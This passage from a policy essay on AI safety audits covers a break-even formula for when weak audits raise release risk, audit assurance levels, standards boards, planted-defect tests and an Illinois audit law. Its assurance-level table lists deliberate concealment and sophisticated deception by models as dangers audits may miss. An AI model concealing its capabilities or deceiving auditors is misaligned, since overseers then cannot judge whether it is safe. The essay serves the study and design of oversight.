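### When an audit raises the risk

We can express Segerie's worry as a calculation that covers only dangerous models. The chance that a developer would release such a model is r₀ without an audit and r₁ after a clean result. As before, q is the chance that the audit finds the danger. We assume that any finding blocks release.

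With an audit, a dangerous model gets out only if the audit misses the danger, which has a chance of 1 − q, and the developer then releases it, which has a chance of r₁. The audit raises the risk when

r₁(1 − q) > r₀

which is the same as q < 1 − r₀/r₁.

Suppose developers release 50% of dangerous models when there is no audit, and 90% of those that pass one. Without audits, they release 500 of every 1,000 dangerous models. An audit that catches 20% of dangerous models stops 200, but the other 800 pass and developers release 720 of them, 220 more than without audits. If the audit catches 70%, they release only 270. An audit has to catch more than about 44% of dangerous models (1 − 0.5/0.9) to reduce the number released.

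| Release without an audit (r₀) | Release after a clean result (r₁) | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 89% |
| 50% | 90% | 44% |
| 50% | 60% | 17% |
| 90% | 95% | 5% |

The formula does not include the share of models that are dangerous, so people who disagree about that share can still agree on the break-even point. A weak audit does the most harm where developers would otherwise be cautious. If Benton is right about competition, r₀ may already be high, meaning that developers would release most dangerous models without an audit. Even a poor audit would then reduce the risk.

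AuditBench's success rates illustrate how much the outcome depends on q, although they are not real values of q. With the 50% and 90% in the example, a q of 51.3%, the success rate on the easiest models, would reduce the share of dangerous models released from 50% to 44%. A q of 22.2%, the rate on the hardest models, would raise it to 70%.

The break-even calculation leaves out a good deal. Findings do not always block release. For example, Anthropic released Mythos 5 after its internal analysis had shown that the model represented some of its own actions as transgressions. If developers release 30% of dangerous models despite a finding, the break-even q in the example rises from 44% to 67%. A clean result may also lead a developer to monitor the model less after release. If that raises the chance that a released dangerous model does harm from 50% to 60%, and findings still always block release,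 the break-even q is 54%.

The formula also leaves out some benefits of audits. Audits can show developers how to fix a model, help investigators after an incident and discourage carelessness during training. They may also let developers release safe models sooner. The formula covers only dangerous models, so it omits this last benefit, along with the harm from false alarms.

Nobody has measured r₀ or r₁ for AI developers. A developer who knew that q was low would be only slightly more willing to release a model after a clean result, so r₁ would stay close to r₀. A large gap after a weak audit is a sign of false assurance. Researchers could estimate the gap by giving experienced decision-makers the same evidence about a model, with and without a clean audit, and comparing their choices.

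### Assurance levels and standards boards

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, to tell readers how much confidence a result deserves.

| Level | Typical length and access | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents | Undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Months; partial access to internals, test logs, staff interviews | Long-running concealment; undisclosed training |
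| 3 | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware |
| 4 | Continuous; hardware checks, several independent teams, surprise inspections | Completely new ways of evading detection |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 audits as a minimum for leading AI systems and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate that level 1 would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. Auditors at level 2 would make some use of model internals, but comprehensive interpretability research starts at level 3. In January 2026, they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible.

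The scheme applies several lessons from older industries. It states what each kind of audit cannot detect, as the pharmacopoeia does for sterility tests, and its higher levels are designed to catch a company that cheats. From level 3 up, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. The experiment in Gujarat supports that rule, but it also suggests problems with levels 1 and 2, which rely on disclosure and limits on conflicts of interest.

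However, the levels mostly describe an audit's access and effort, not how often it finds a defect. American nuclear plants once judged inspections similarly, by whether inspectors had followed the rules. Full access to a model makes it possible to find some defects, but AuditBench's internal tools, which had that access, seldom improved on chat alone.

Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of American public companies. Manheim and colleagues propose an AI Audit Standards Board because written standards go out of date too quickly. They note that ChatGPT's underlying model and the ways people could use it both changed in less than a year, so an audit standard written for its launch would soon have been inadequate. They also want auditors to examine how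 a company develops its models, since examining the finished product may not be enough to tell whether it is safe.

Advocates of a standards board for AI cite the existing bodies in aviation, nuclear power, medicines and accounting. The FAA, the NRC and the pharmacopoeia were all in place when the failures in their industries happened, and their standards improved mostly after accidents or blind trials had exposed a weakness. A board for AI would be most useful if it ran blind trials itself instead of waiting for accidents.

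AI auditors could be required to find defects planted in a secret collection of models before their reports count, much as the American nuclear programme tests inspectors with flawed steel plates. Secrecy would matter. Manheim and colleagues note that OpenAI had access to many of the questions and answers in FrontierMath, a mathematics test meant to measure its models.

Auditors could report a detection rate beside every clean result. As a first step, they could disclose their access and methods, because Casper and colleagues argue that an audit's results cannot be properly interpreted without them. One auditor may only have sent the model prompts, while another may have examined its weights, retrained it to expose hidden abilities and read the developer's own test results. Both could truthfully report that they found no dangerous behaviour. Developers worry that their models could be stolen,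 but Casper and colleagues describe ways to let auditors run any analysis on a model without being able to copy it.

Readers would learn more from an audit's detection rate than from a description of the auditor's access. Suppose an auditor reports a clean result and says the same procedure found 18 of 20 planted defects. If 10% of such models are dangerous and the procedure detects 90% of them, the clean result lowers the chance that this model is dangerous to 1.1%. But 20 defects is a small sample, and the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 72%, which would leave a 3% chance.

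Detection rates for planted defects could also create false assurance. A developer could plant easy defects and advertise a high score, and even an accurate score may not apply to dangers that arise in ordinary training. An independent body should therefore choose the defects, and auditors should report results separately for each kind, along with false alarms on sound models. Readers would still be uncertain about real dangers, but they would know if a procedure regularly misses planted defects.

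### Illinois's audits from 2028

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than a set amount of computing power. These companies must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

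The Act requires each of these companies to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The framework must explain how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, protects its unreleased models from theft and handles the risks of using its models internally. The auditor checks whether the company has followed its framework and the Act's other rules on publication, and assesses its internal controls.

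The Act does not require the auditor to test a model or examine its internal workings. If a company's framework commits it to an interpretability audit before each release, the Illinois auditor can check that the audit took place, but does not have to find out how many defects it would have caught. A company could follow a weak framework faithfully and get a clean report, just as Boeing and the FAA followed the Changed Product Rule.

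There is a reasonable case for starting this way. Amodei argued in 2025 that governments should require companies to disclose their safety practices, but should not yet require "brain scans" of models because it was not clear what a law should ask for. Compliance audits make such disclosures more reliable. Under the Act, the auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

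The auditor must describe its methods and the information it reviewed, and the company must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days. Readers will therefore see at least part of what the auditor examined, which is more than the NRC recorded about its decision on Davis-Besse.

The payment rules are weaker. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the company still chooses and pays its auditor, as Gujarat's factories did under the old system, and can hire a different one the next year. The Act's audit provisions don't include random assignment, payment from a central fund or repeat measurements, which were the main changes researchers tested in Gujarat.
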